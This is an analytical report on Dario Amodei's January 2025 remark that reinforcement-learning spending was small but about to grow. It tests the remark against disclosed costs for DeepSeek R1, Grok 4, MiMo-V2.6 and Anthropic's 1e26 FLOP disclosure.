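# Dario Amodei's January 2025 Claim That Spending on Reinforcement Learning Was Small but About to Grow

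## What did Amodei say about reinforcement learning spending, and why?

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. His essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published on his website in late January 2025, defended US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. As part of that argument, he wrote that every AI company was still spending little on reinforcement learning (RL), a kind of training that had recently made models much better at mathematics and programming. He added that companies were working to raise that spending to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. People inside the leading companies had seldom given figures for how they divided their computing power among kinds of training, so forecasters used the remark as evidence of that division and of how long the fast growth in RL could last.

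### The DeepSeek releases

Amodei was responding to a market panic over DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. DeepSeek had released a model called V3 in late December 2024 and a second model, R1, in the week before he wrote. R1 rivalled o1, the flagship model of the American company OpenAI, on important tests and was about 27 times cheaper. On Monday 27 January, shares of Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, fell by about 17%. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in *DeepSeek Made it Even Harder for US AI Companies to Ever Reach Profitability*, put the loss at a record $600 billion. According to Lovely, the story that took hold was that a small Chinese firm had matched billion-dollar American models for only millions of dollars.

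If so, chips mattered less than investors had thought. Perhaps the export controls, which had barred Nvidia from selling its best chips to China since October 2022, had also failed. Michael Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, raised that second possibility with Amodei a few weeks later, in the council's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. But Amodei held that DeepSeek's success made the controls more important. His essay is undated, but the programmer Simon Willison (2025) linked to it on 29 January in a blog post with the same title, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*.

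### Pretraining and the RL stage

Companies build a modern language model in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict very large amounts of text, much of it from the internet. In the later reinforcement learning (RL) stage, the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for good results, and the training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. A reasoning model has learned through RL to write out a long chain of thought before it answers.

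DeepSeek's two releases show the stages separately. Amodei called V3 a pure pretrained model, though in a footnote he allowed for the tiny amount of RL that was usual in earlier models. R1 is V3 with a full RL stage added. The DeepLearning.AI newsletter *DeepSeek’s Open Reasoning Model, Affordable Humanoid Robots, Texas’ Restrictive AI Law* describes how DeepSeek trained R1. Simple rules scored each attempt at a mathematics problem, with one reward for a final answer in a form that a program could check and another for setting out the reasoning between markers. DeepSeek also collected about 600,000 correct answers from unfinished versions of R1, added 200,000 examples of other kinds, such as translations, and trained the model on the mixture before a last round of RL.

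Much of the work in such a stage is generating the model's attempts. On 5 February, speaking to Jordan Schneider (2025) on *ChinaTalk*, a podcast on China and technology, Amodei described R1's second stage as a mix of training and inference, which means running a model to produce text. This mix matters when measuring the stage's size, because there are several ways to count. Researchers often count FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and a large training run might use 1e26 FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). They also count GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one AI chip used for one hour, however much arithmetic the chip does. Multiplying GPU-hours by a rental price gives a cost in dollars. In written testimony to the science committee of the US House of Representatives, the policy analyst Gregory Allen puts V3's cost at $5.576 million at $2 per GPU-hour, which implies about 2.8 million GPU-hours.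 This cost excludes the hundreds of experiments that came first.

Amodei gave all his figures in dollars. In pretraining, spending and FLOP rise more or less together, but in RL they can diverge because a chip generating text one token at a time usually leaves much of its arithmetic capacity idle. An hour of RL may therefore cost as much as an hour of pretraining but use far fewer FLOP.

### Three dynamics

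Before discussing policy, Amodei described three regularities in AI development. The first is the scaling law, which holds that more training smoothly improves results, other things being equal. In his illustrative example, a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40%, and a $100 million model solves 60%. Each additional 20 percentage points requires a model that costs ten times as much.

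He called the second "shifting the curve." Researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computing, and Amodei described each as a compute multiplier. With a multiplier of 2, the 40% model costs $5 million instead of $10 million. By his account, every frontier company regularly finds small multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes one of about 2, and once in a while one of about 10. In 2020 his team estimated the combined effect of better algorithms at 1.68 times a year. For early 2025 he guessed about 4 times a year, a figure that also included hardware and efficiency. Companies spend the savings, and more, on better models because a better model is worth so much. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he said spending was growing something like 10 times a year, on top of the fourfold fall in cost. Together the two rates multiply effective spending by 40 each year, which is worth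 about 32 points on his illustrative curve.

Amodei used this second regularity to argue that V3's low cost was unremarkable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's model of mid-2024, had cost "a few $10M's" to train. On trend, an equally good model should have cost a third to a quarter as much by the end of the year. He judged V3 to be about a factor of 2 behind on the curve, so a model of its quality could cost an eighth as much and still be on trend. DeepSeek reported a cost of about $6 million, and eight times that is $48 million, which is at or above what "a few" tens of millions suggests. V3's cost therefore fit the trend, and the model was notable mainly because a Chinese company had got there first.

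R1 has a different explanation, which comes from the third regularity. Amodei wrote that the thing companies scale up changes every so often. From 2020 to 2023 it was pretraining. In 2024 companies also began to scale RL on chains of thought, most visibly OpenAI, which released a preview of o1 in September. This method greatly improved results on mathematics, coding competitions and similar tasks with objectively measurable answers. Because the method was new, companies were still near the start of its scaling curve.

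### The four claims

The RL passage takes up only a few sentences of the essay, with a second short passage on R1 further down. Between them they contain four claims that can be tested separately:

1. Spending on the RL stage was small for all players.
2. Spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million was enough to bring huge gains.
3. Companies were working very quickly to scale the stage up to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars.
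4. The period in which several companies could build good reasoning models was temporary and would end rapidly.

Amodei did not say how much he meant by "small". He did not tie the $0.1 million and $1 million in his second claim to any particular model, so they don't establish that companies were spending about $1 million each. They may just be round numbers for the lower part of a curve. About R1 he wrote only that producing it from V3 "was probably very cheap", and DeepSeek did not publish a cost until later in the year.

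The second claim makes most sense alongside the scaling law. Suppose that RL follows the same kind of curve as pretraining, with a fixed gain for every tenfold increase in spending. The step from $0.1 million to $1 million then costs an extra $0.9 million. The next gain of the same size costs $9 million, the one after it $90 million, and the step from $100 million to $1 billion costs $900 million. Each step costs more because the company has already taken the cheaper ones, not because the method has got worse. On this reading, the second and third claims describe two ends of one curve, and anyone who extrapolates from the speed of progress in late 2024 is relying on the end where a large improvement cost less than $1 million.

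The third claim describes an effort under way. Amodei named no company and gave no date by which any company would reach hundreds of millions of dollars. He also did not say whether he meant the RL stage of a single released model or everything a company spends on RL, including experiments, although elsewhere in the essay he separated the $6 million for V3's training from DeepSeek's much larger total spending. A forecaster can derive very different growth rates from the claim depending on which kind of spending they assume he meant.

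Spending hundreds of millions of dollars on the RL stage alone would be roughly ten times what Amodei said Anthropic had paid to train all of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If RL spending had started at $1 million and grown tenfold a year, the rate he later gave for spending on models generally, it would have reached $100 million in two years and $1 billion in three. His phrase "very quickly" suggests that he expected faster growth, though this is an inference from two words.

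The fourth claim rests on what Amodei called the "crossover point". A powerful new method was so cheap that any company with a strong pretrained model could use it effectively, and several had. As everyone moved up the curve, keeping up would cost more and fewer companies could afford it. "Good" in this claim has to mean close to the best available at the time, because by his own second regularity a model of R1's quality should get cheaper every year, which would not reduce the number of companies able to build one. In the ChinaTalk interview, he said explicitly that he expected several players to produce models of that quality very cheaply, while several, probably including DeepSeek, spent much more on far more powerful ones.

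### Why the claims mattered to the case for export controls

Amodei needed to explain how DeepSeek, with limited access to chips, could match OpenAI's reasoning model, without conceding that chips had stopped mattering. He could do so by arguing that the method was new. If R1 was cheap because no company had yet scaled up RL very far, its low cost was specific to the winter of 2024–25. Once the RL stage cost hundreds of millions of dollars, the company with more chips would again have the better model.

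Press reports said DeepSeek had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, worth about $1 billion, and Amodei guessed that the large US companies had only two or three times as many. DeepSeek's achievement therefore relied on substantial hardware. But Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things to need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, most likely in 2026 or 2027. He argued that smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $100 billion, so export controls would be effective at the larger scale even if they had not been at the scale of R1.

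Amodei also used his claims about RL to argue that the government should ban exports to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia could still legally sell there. The H20 is poor at training but good at inference. Amodei told ChinaTalk that DeepSeek could not have used H20s to pretrain V3 but might have used them for part of R1's second stage. The new method relied increasingly on inference, so exporting the H20 would no longer be harmless if the RL stage grew a hundredfold or more.

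The inference from R1's low cost has a weak point. The RL stage could have been cheap because it was new, but also because DeepSeek came second. OpenAI had already shown that the approach worked, and there were reports that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of American models, which is called distillation. Amodei took no position on those reports and accepted DeepSeek's account of its own training for the sake of argument. The difference matters most for the fourth claim. Rising budgets among the leaders should shut followers out if R1 was cheap mainly because companies were low on the curve. But if it was cheap mainly because following is easier than leading, followers could stay close for a fraction of the leaders' spending, however high that went. Neither the argument about V3 and the cost trend nor the count of DeepSeek's chips depends on why R1 was cheap. The case for controls could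 therefore survive the failure of the fourth claim, though its supporters would lose their neatest reply to R1.

### What Amodei said later

Amodei's later comments on RL were more about whether it would keep working than what it cost. At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, a questioner asked whether AI companies would run out of text to train on. Amodei answered that reasoning models had reduced the need for such data because they could learn from their own chains of thought. Companies had so far applied the method mostly to mathematics and programming, and he did not think extending it would be terribly difficult. Yet when Froman asked what could stop progress, one of Amodei's top three answers was that the field might be wrong about the new paradigm, either because it was less broad than it seemed or because some insight was missing. In January he had written as though spending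 would reach billions in time. The risk he named in March made that growth conditional, since companies would have little reason to spend billions on a method that improved only mathematics and code.

By the summer he was describing the growth as already happening. On 30 July he told Alex Kantrowitz, host of the Big Technology podcast, that pretraining and RL were "scaling up together", in Anthropic's models and in those of other companies (transcribed in The Singju Post, 2025). He saw nothing to block either. Progress was still faster in mathematics and code than in more subjective tasks, which he called a temporary obstacle. The statement partly supports the third claim, but he did not say how large the increase was. Later in the interview he spoke of models that cost $100 million, $1 billion and $10 billion in successive years, as part of a thought experiment about how AI companies make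 profits. He said that these figures were not Anthropic's, and they cover the training of whole models, so they do not show how much was spent on RL.

Amodei made the remark that bears most directly on the second claim in early 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Patel objected that nobody had published a scaling law for RL comparable to the one for pretraining. Amodei replied that other companies had reported results on mathematics contests that rose log-linearly with training time, meaning by a fixed amount each time training time was multiplied by the same factor. He said Anthropic saw the same pattern across a wide variety of RL tasks. On that curve, a first step costs $0.9 million and a later one of equal size costs $900 million.

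## How small was the spending, and how good is the remark as evidence?

When Amodei wrote that spending on the RL stage was small for all players, outsiders could not check the claim, because no leading company had published what the stage cost. DeepSeek has since published its costs for R1, and a few other developers have given enough detail to estimate theirs. Each of those runs cost less than $1 million. OpenAI, whose o1 started the race, has not disclosed its figures.

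### What R1 cost

Soon after R1's release, Ege Erdil made a detailed estimate in *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI models. Erdil worked from DeepSeek's description of R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1 that DeepSeek made by applying RL directly to V3. At each step of that training, the model wrote several answers to each question in a batch.

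Erdil estimated from the charts in DeepSeek's paper that the training took about 8,000 steps and that answers averaged about 4,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The paper did not give the batch size, so he assumed 1,024 questions with 64 answers each, as in DeepSeek's earlier work. Multiplying the four numbers gives about 2 trillion tokens. V3 uses 37 billion parameters, its adjustable internal numbers, to process each token, and Erdil allowed 8 FLOP per parameter. That comes to about 6e23 FLOP, or 20% of the 3e24 FLOP used to pretrain V3. If the chips worked as efficiently as they had in pretraining, this would have cost about $1 million. He said the batch size was his largest source of uncertainty.

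DeepSeek's own figure was lower. It appeared in the supplement to Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published on 17 September 2025. The updated preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives the breakdown at $2 per hour for an H800, the Nvidia chip DeepSeek used:

| Part of the work | GPU-hours | Cost |
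|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

These numbers match the hardware use reported in the preprint. DeepSeek ran 512 chips for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero (101,376 GPU-hours) and for about 80 hours to train R1 (40,960 GPU-hours).

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) rounds R1-Zero's total to 100,000 GPU-hours and calls it 3.75% of pretraining compute. That percentage is a share of chip time, since it matches the 2.664 million GPU-hours that the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives for pretraining. On the same basis, the total for all of R1 is 5.5%. After pretraining, V3 took another 119,000 GPU-hours to extend the length of text it could handle. Its post-training, the last stage of its development, took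 only 5,000. R1's total was therefore small beside pretraining but about 29 times that of V3's post-training.

Erdil's 20% and the later 3.75% differ because two of his assumptions were wrong in opposite directions. DeepSeek used 32 questions with 16 answers each, so each step involved 512 answers rather than the 65,536 he assumed. The total over 10,400 steps was 5.3 million answers, about a hundredth of his figure. But the chip time was about a fifth of what he had implied, so the chips must have done far less arithmetic per hour than he assumed. At his average of 4,000 tokens per answer, R1-Zero needed only about 6e21 FLOP, or 0.2% of V3's pretraining. The true average may have been higher, since DeepSeek allowed answers of up to 32,768 tokens and later 65,536, but the share stays below 1% even at an average of 12,000. R1-Zero's RL share was therefore about 4% in chip time and probably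 under 1% in FLOP.

### The other disclosed runs

Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra scored about as well as R1 and o1. According to *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), the model's reasoning RL took about 140,000 hours on H100 chips, which would cost $280,000 at $2 an hour. In May 2025 Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, converted this to FLOP. An H100 can perform about 1e15 operations per second, and he assumed the run used 30% of that capacity, which gives 1.5e23 FLOP. Nvidia had started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4e25 FLOP to pretrain, so the RL share was about 0.4%. R1-Zero's training appears to have used much less than 30% of its chips' capacity, and if Nvidia's run did too, the RL share was even lower.

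You also estimated that RL for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning took less than 0.01% of its pretraining compute, though the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) describes an RL stage only for a variant called Phi-4-reasoning-plus. Microsoft trained that variant for 90 steps, with 64 mathematics problems per step and 8 answers to each. If each answer took 10,000 tokens, as You guessed, the run used 460 million tokens and about 4e19 FLOP. It raised the model's result on AIME, a difficult mathematics contest, by more than 10%.

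Both companies had first trained their models on another model's reasoning. Nvidia used worked answers from R1, which brought Ultra close to R1's level before any RL. Microsoft used more than 1.4 million examples with answers from OpenAI's o3-mini. Much of the skill was in place when the RL stage began, and other companies had paid to produce it. These two runs are therefore weak evidence of what it costs to advance the frontier.

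R1 is a better test. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek told *Nature*'s referees R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, although V3's web data would have included some AI-generated text. Another disclosed run, the RL stage of the Chinese model MiniMax-M1, cost slightly more. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) puts it at $0.53 million for three weeks on 512 H800s.

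OpenAI has disclosed only a ratio. When it launched o3 in April 2025, four months after o1, it showed a chart in which o3 had ten times as much training compute as o1. The presenters did not explain the axis, but You argued that it almost certainly meant RL compute, because the earliest version of o1 on the chart had about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored around 25% on AIME. A model with so little total training would be unlikely to do that. In his essay, Amodei judged that o1 and R1 "appear to be at similar scale". If o1's RL stage cost about $300,000, o3's cost about $3 million. But You thought o1 was probably larger than R1, which would make its training more expensive, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how efficient that training was.

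### From dollars to a forecast

A forecaster has to convert Amodei's dollar figures into FLOP to use them. The rate used here comes from DeepSeek-V3, whose training took 3e24 FLOP and cost about $6 million, or about 5e17 FLOP per dollar. At that rate, $1 million buys 5e23 FLOP, and 1e26 FLOP costs $200 million.

The dollar-to-FLOP rate comes from pretraining, so it overstates how much arithmetic an RL budget buys. At that rate, R1-Zero's $202,000 buys 1e23 FLOP, more than ten times the 6e21 estimated from the number of answers. But dollars and chip time are better measures than FLOP for predicting when fast growth must end, because they are what a company runs out of.

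You's argument begins with the tenfold step from o1 to o3. How long such steps could continue depended on how far RL runs were below the largest training runs, which had passed 1e26 FLOP. He used Amodei's remark to set an upper limit on RL compute. If companies were still working towards spending hundreds of millions of dollars on RL, their current runs cost much less than that, and so used less than 1e26 FLOP. R1 and Llama-Nemotron Ultra suggested a lower limit, since he put both above 1e23 FLOP and thought o1 and especially o3 could have used more. The gap was therefore probably no more than a factor of 1,000, or three tenfold steps.

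If RL compute grew tenfold every three to five months, it would close such a gap in about a year. It could not keep growing that fast afterward, because it is part of total training compute, which was growing about fourfold a year. Josh You concluded that RL growth would slow to that rate and that progress in reasoning models might slow with it.

The same pace can be applied to Amodei's own figures, starting from $1 million in January 2025:

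| Cost of an RL run | FLOP at V3's rate | Tenfold every three months | Tenfold every five months |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 5e23 | January 2025 | January 2025 |
| $10 million | 5e24 | April 2025 | June 2025 |
| $100 million | 5e25 | July 2025 | November 2025 |
| $1 billion | 5e26 | October 2025 | April 2026 |

If the frontier stood at 1e26 FLOP in January 2025 and grew fourfold a year, RL would reach it after about 8 months at the faster pace and 15 months at the slower one.

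Starting from DeepSeek's $294,000 delays each of these dates by only two or three months. The growth rate matters far more than the starting figure, and it comes from a single interval between two models at one company. At tenfold growth a year, the $100 million run would not arrive until January 2027.

According to You, growth might stall before reaching the frontier if companies run short of suitable training problems, if skills learned in mathematics and code don't carry over to less exact subjects, or if research costs stay high relative to the cost of the training runs themselves. He also allowed that progress could stay fast after compute growth slowed, if better data and algorithms had produced most of the gains so far.

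Matthew Barnett, also writing for Epoch AI, saw the same room for growth without relying on Amodei. He compared Erdil's $1 million figure with the tens of millions that leading companies often spent on pretraining, and expected much better results as RL budgets grew by another few orders of magnitude. Erdil's figure was more than three times too high, so there was more room for growth than Barnett thought.

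### How far to trust the remark

The remark is better evidence for an upper limit on spending than for any particular amount. A company working to raise its spending to hundreds of millions of dollars has not yet reached that level, and this holds even if Amodei made up $0.1 million and $1 million as round numbers. Amodei's argument did not need those figures to describe a real model, and You was unsure whether they did.

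The ceiling is less certain for companies other than Anthropic. Amodei knew his own company's budget, and when he discussed what Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost, he wrote that he could only speak for Anthropic. He put no such limit on his statement about "all players", though his beliefs about the others were presumably guesses informed by Anthropic's data. Anthropic did not release a reasoning model until the following month, whereas OpenAI had reportedly worked on them since 2023 and had already announced o3. His guess is therefore weakest for OpenAI, which probably spent the most.

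Amodei was also arguing for export controls, and it helped his case if RL was cheap at the time but would soon be expensive. The disclosed costs largely remove the worry that this biased his claim that spending was small. They don't remove it for his forecast that spending would grow, although he was in a good position to know what Anthropic intended.

A larger problem is that the cost of a run leaves out the experiments behind it. DeepSeek tried its method on a smaller model, with 30 billion parameters, before training R1, and the $294,000 does not appear to include that work. *Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report on a set of openly documented models, explains why RL may require more of this work than pretraining. The theory of RL is less developed, so Olmo 3's developers ran each post-training stage several times to find good settings. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours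 on a study whose largest run took 100,000. If the leading companies were experimenting at a similar ratio, their total spending on RL was several times the cost of their released models' RL stages. That total could still have been small next to pretraining, but the disclosed costs don't show whether it was.

The remark fits well with figures that became public only after Amodei wrote it. R1, Llama-Nemotron Ultra and MiniMax-M1 cost about $294,000, $280,000 and $530,000, all within his range of $0.1 million to $1 million. But the sample is skewed, because it consists of developers who publish their methods and were following OpenAI. Erdil's estimate of $1 million matches the top of that range, but it should not count as further support because it relied on a batch size more than a hundred times too large.

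The remark is good evidence that RL runs at the end of 2024 cost far less than $100 million, and fair evidence that a competitive run could cost under $1 million. It is poor evidence of what OpenAI spent.

### How the illustration became a finding

The Decoder's news summary of You's analysis, *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*, left out his caveats. It said Amodei "thinks investments of $1 million in reasoning training are enough for major progress", which turned Amodei's comparison of two points on a curve into a statement about what a company needs to spend. It also omitted You's doubt about whether the figures described any real model. The summary said R1 was "reportedly" trained with about 6e23 FLOP, although Erdil had calculated that number and DeepSeek had reported no such figure.

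DeepSeek's bill was also misread in September. ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water on big tech’s massive AI spending* presented $294,000 as the whole cost of training R1 and said it had "completely shot down" Amodei's mid-2024 projection that a new model could one day cost $100 billion. The sum covers only the work done after V3 existed. Scientific American's article noted that it came on top of roughly $6 million for the base model, though the line under its headline also gave the model's price as $300,000. A low bill for an RL stage in the winter of 2024–25 matches what Amodei described in January and has no bearing on what a frontier model would cost several years later.

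## Did spending reach hundreds of millions and billions of dollars?

Amodei's third claim was that companies were working to increase spending on the RL stage to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. If he meant the cost of one model's RL stage, xAI probably reached hundreds of millions within six months, but there is no good evidence that any company has reached billions. If he meant everything a company spends on RL, including experiments, training tasks and data, the largest companies have very likely spent hundreds of millions, and some may have spent more than $1 billion.

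### One model's RL stage, June 2025 to October 2026

In June 2025, more than four months after the essay, Dylan Patel and AJ Kourabi (2025) judged in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* that AI companies' spending on RL was still generally small, especially compared with pretraining. They were writing for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, and gave no figure for any company. They wrote that companies readily spent billions on pretraining, and expected them to spend much more on RL than they had so far.

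The first sign of a large jump came a month later, when Elon Musk's xAI launched Grok 4. xAI said it had used its cluster of 200,000 chips to run RL "at pretraining scale". The opening slide of its launch presentation appeared to show as much compute for RL as for pretraining, a ratio that no company had claimed before.

xAI gave no cost, but a rough one can be worked out. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute on the forum LessWrong, suggested three months on 100,000 H100 chips as a plausible size for each of the two stages. That is about 216 million GPU-hours, or $430 million at $2 an hour. The figure is soft, since the slide was ambiguous, Nesov's three months was an illustration, and xAI owned chips rather than renting them at a market price. But it would have to be more than four times too high for the RL stage to have cost less than $100 million. Even half of it is over 700 times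 what DeepSeek spent on R1.

Developers that publish more about their training were spending far less. In December 2025, DeepSeek reported that the post-training compute budget for its V3.2 model exceeded 10% of the pretraining cost, compared with 5.5% for R1. V3.2 descends from V3, and 10% of V3's pretraining cost is about $0.5 million. RL accounted for only part of the post-training budget, which also covered fine-tuning on examples.

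*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) described the leading companies as "laser focused" on scaling RL compute by January 2026, but its estimates of post-training compute varied widely by company. It put post-training for Alibaba's Qwen models at about 5% of pretraining compute. Kourabi and Patel thought Google had probably spent under 5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro by its launch, and a higher share on Gemini 3 that was still small relative to other companies. By their account, OpenAI had built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so all its gains over 18 months came from post-training. This suggests that RL's share of compute at OpenAI was high and rising, but it doesn't show how much OpenAI spent.

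In February 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, announced Composer 1.5. Cursor said it had scaled RL 20 times further than for the previous Composer, and that post-training had used more compute than pretraining the base model. It also gave no dollar figure. A company can reach a high RL share without spending much if its base model was cheap to pretrain. If Composer's base model had cost as much to pretrain as DeepSeek-V3, post-training would have exceeded that cost at a little over $5 million.

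The best-documented recent case comes from the electronics company Xiaomi. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report from October, gives the cost of the RL stage as $2.6 million for the larger model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, and $0.9 million for the smaller one, Flash. Xiaomi did not give a pretraining cost, but we can estimate it with the usual rule of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token. Pro uses 42 billion parameters for each token and trained on 30 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about 7.6e24 FLOP. By the same rule, V3's pretraining took 3.3e24 FLOP, and it cost about $5.3 million. At that rate, Pro's pretraining would have cost about $12 million, so RL cost about 21% as much as pretraining. The same method gives about 13% for Flash. Both percentages would be lower if the comparison included mid-training, an extra stage between pretraining and RL.

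| Model | Date | RL or post-training relative to pretraining | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | January 2025 | 5.5% | $294,000 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | About equal, in chip time | $430 million, if each stage took three months on 100,000 chips |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | More than 10% | More than $0.5 million |
| Composer 1.5 | February 2026 | More than 100% | Undisclosed |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | October 2026 | About 21% | $2.6 million |

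From R1 to MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the cost of the RL stage rose about ninefold in 21 months, whereas Epoch AI had assumed a tenfold rise every three to five months. Grok 4 roughly fits the fast end of Epoch's timetable, which reached $100 million in July 2025, but the open developers' spending is far below it. They started with much smaller budgets, so their slower growth is weak evidence about OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Their spending does show that the RL stage of a serious model in late 2026 can cost less than $10 million.

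### Why equal chip time is not equal arithmetic

Nesov thinks the Grok 4 slide almost certainly compared chip time. Chips do less arithmetic per hour in RL than in pretraining. In pretraining, a chip reads part of the model from memory and applies it to thousands of tokens at once. In RL, the model has to generate text, and each new token requires another pass through the model's parameters, so a chip spends much of its time waiting for memory unless it works on many answers at once.

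Nesov estimated the gap from the prices companies charge for using their models. Processing a customer's input resembles pretraining, because the chip can handle many tokens in parallel, while generating output resembles generating attempts in RL. xAI charged $3 per million input tokens for Grok 4 and $15 per million output tokens. If prices are proportional to chip time, an output token takes five times as much chip time as an input token for about the same arithmetic. On that estimate, an RL stage that lasted as long as a pretraining run of 3e26 FLOP would use about 6e25 FLOP. RL would then account for 50% of Grok 4's training chip time but only 17% of its training FLOP.

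A factor of five is probably too high for an RL stage as a whole, because the chips also have to train on the attempts, and that part runs more like pretraining. Xiaomi reports that generating attempts took 43.8% of the cost of MiMo-V2.6-Pro's RL stage, training on them 43.5%, and grading them 12.7%. By the usual rule, generating a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes 6, so generation did about a third as much arithmetic as training for about the same money. If grading was as inefficient as generation, a dollar spent on training alone bought roughly 1.6 times as much arithmetic as a dollar spent on the whole stage.

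Xiaomi had also worked hard to keep its chips busy. Each training step used about 25,000 attempts of 110,000 to 150,000 tokens. Some attempts take much longer than others, so once Xiaomi had enough finished attempts for a batch, it paused the rest and resumed them after updating the model. A company that scaled up quickly in early 2025 may have kept its chips less busy. A gap of 1.6 would put RL's share of Grok 4's training FLOP at about 38% instead of 17%.

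Epoch AI's own assumptions are also unsettled. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assumed that pretraining uses 15–35% of a chip's peak arithmetic speed. For RL, they assumed 5–20% in the main text but 1–10% in the appendix. Using the geometric mean of each range, pretraining's utilization is a little over twice that of RL with the main text's figures and about seven times with the appendix's.

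### Anthropic's 1e26 disclosure

Until December 2026, there was almost no evidence about spending at Amodei's own company, Anthropic. On 4 December, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published data on the company's models going back to 2023 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan was responding to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies limit themselves according to how well their pretrained models predict text.

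Along with that data, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 1e26 FLOP each to train, and many took far less. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure, attributes the statement to Kaplan and to Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, who added that outsiders tended to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), by a LessWrong user, McCandlish also clarified that the figure includes RL.

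At V3's rate, 1e26 FLOP costs $160 million to $200 million, depending on rounding. The RL stage of such a model would therefore cost less than that if its chips worked as efficiently as in pretraining. The table uses the higher figure to show what the RL stage would cost for a model at the 1e26 limit, both at V3's rate and with Nesov's fivefold gap.

| RL's part of the FLOP | Cost at V3's rate | Cost with a fivefold gap |
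|---|---|---|
| 20% | $40 million | $200 million |
| 50% | $100 million | $500 million |
| 100% | $200 million | $1 billion |

The last row is impossible, since pretraining takes some of the total. An RL stage costing billions would therefore need chips running far less efficiently than Nesov assumed. R1-Zero's chips may have run that inefficiently, since they appear to have done less than a tenth of the arithmetic that V3's rate implies, but a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars has a strong reason to fix that. Newer chips also do more arithmetic per dollar than the ones DeepSeek used, which lowers every figure in the table. RL spending in the billions can be dismissed for most of the 2026 Claude models. Spending in the hundreds of millions remains possible for those near the limit, but not for the many that used much less compute.

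In a reply to backslashN, Nesov pointed out that the word "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more than 1e26 FLOP, and probably Opus 5.5 as well. He considered 3e26 a possible figure for Fable 5. At $200 million per 1e26 FLOP, that is $600 million for the whole run. If half the arithmetic went to RL, multiplying that half by a fivefold gap means the RL stage alone would have cost $1.5 billion. These assumptions are all at the high end, so a billion-dollar RL stage at Anthropic can't be ruled out, but this calculation is no reason to believe there was one.

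Nesov's own guesses also show how little outsiders knew. He had thought Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with about 50,000 H100s' worth of compute, and he cut this to about 25,000 after the disclosure. The clarification that backslashN reported also leaves unclear whether the 1e26 includes the work of separate models that grade attempts, which took an eighth of Xiaomi's RL budget. None of this applies to OpenAI or Google, which have not made a comparable statement.

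Kaplan also suggested that a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 1e26 FLOP in one training run, because algorithms were improving so fast. If so, a billion-dollar RL stage may not be necessary to lead the field. He wrote that compute would still be perhaps the most important resource, since companies need so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and RL. Much of that spending is not part of any final training run.

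### What a whole company spends on RL

Denain and Wu measured how large that outside spending is. They started from Epoch AI's earlier estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, including about $500 million on the final training runs of released models. They then added two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of each model these two companies released from its FLOP count, an assumed chip efficiency and a price of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour.

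| Company | R&D compute spending | Part spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a guess about one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share falls to about 12%. Either way, all three companies spent most of the money on something other than the final runs.

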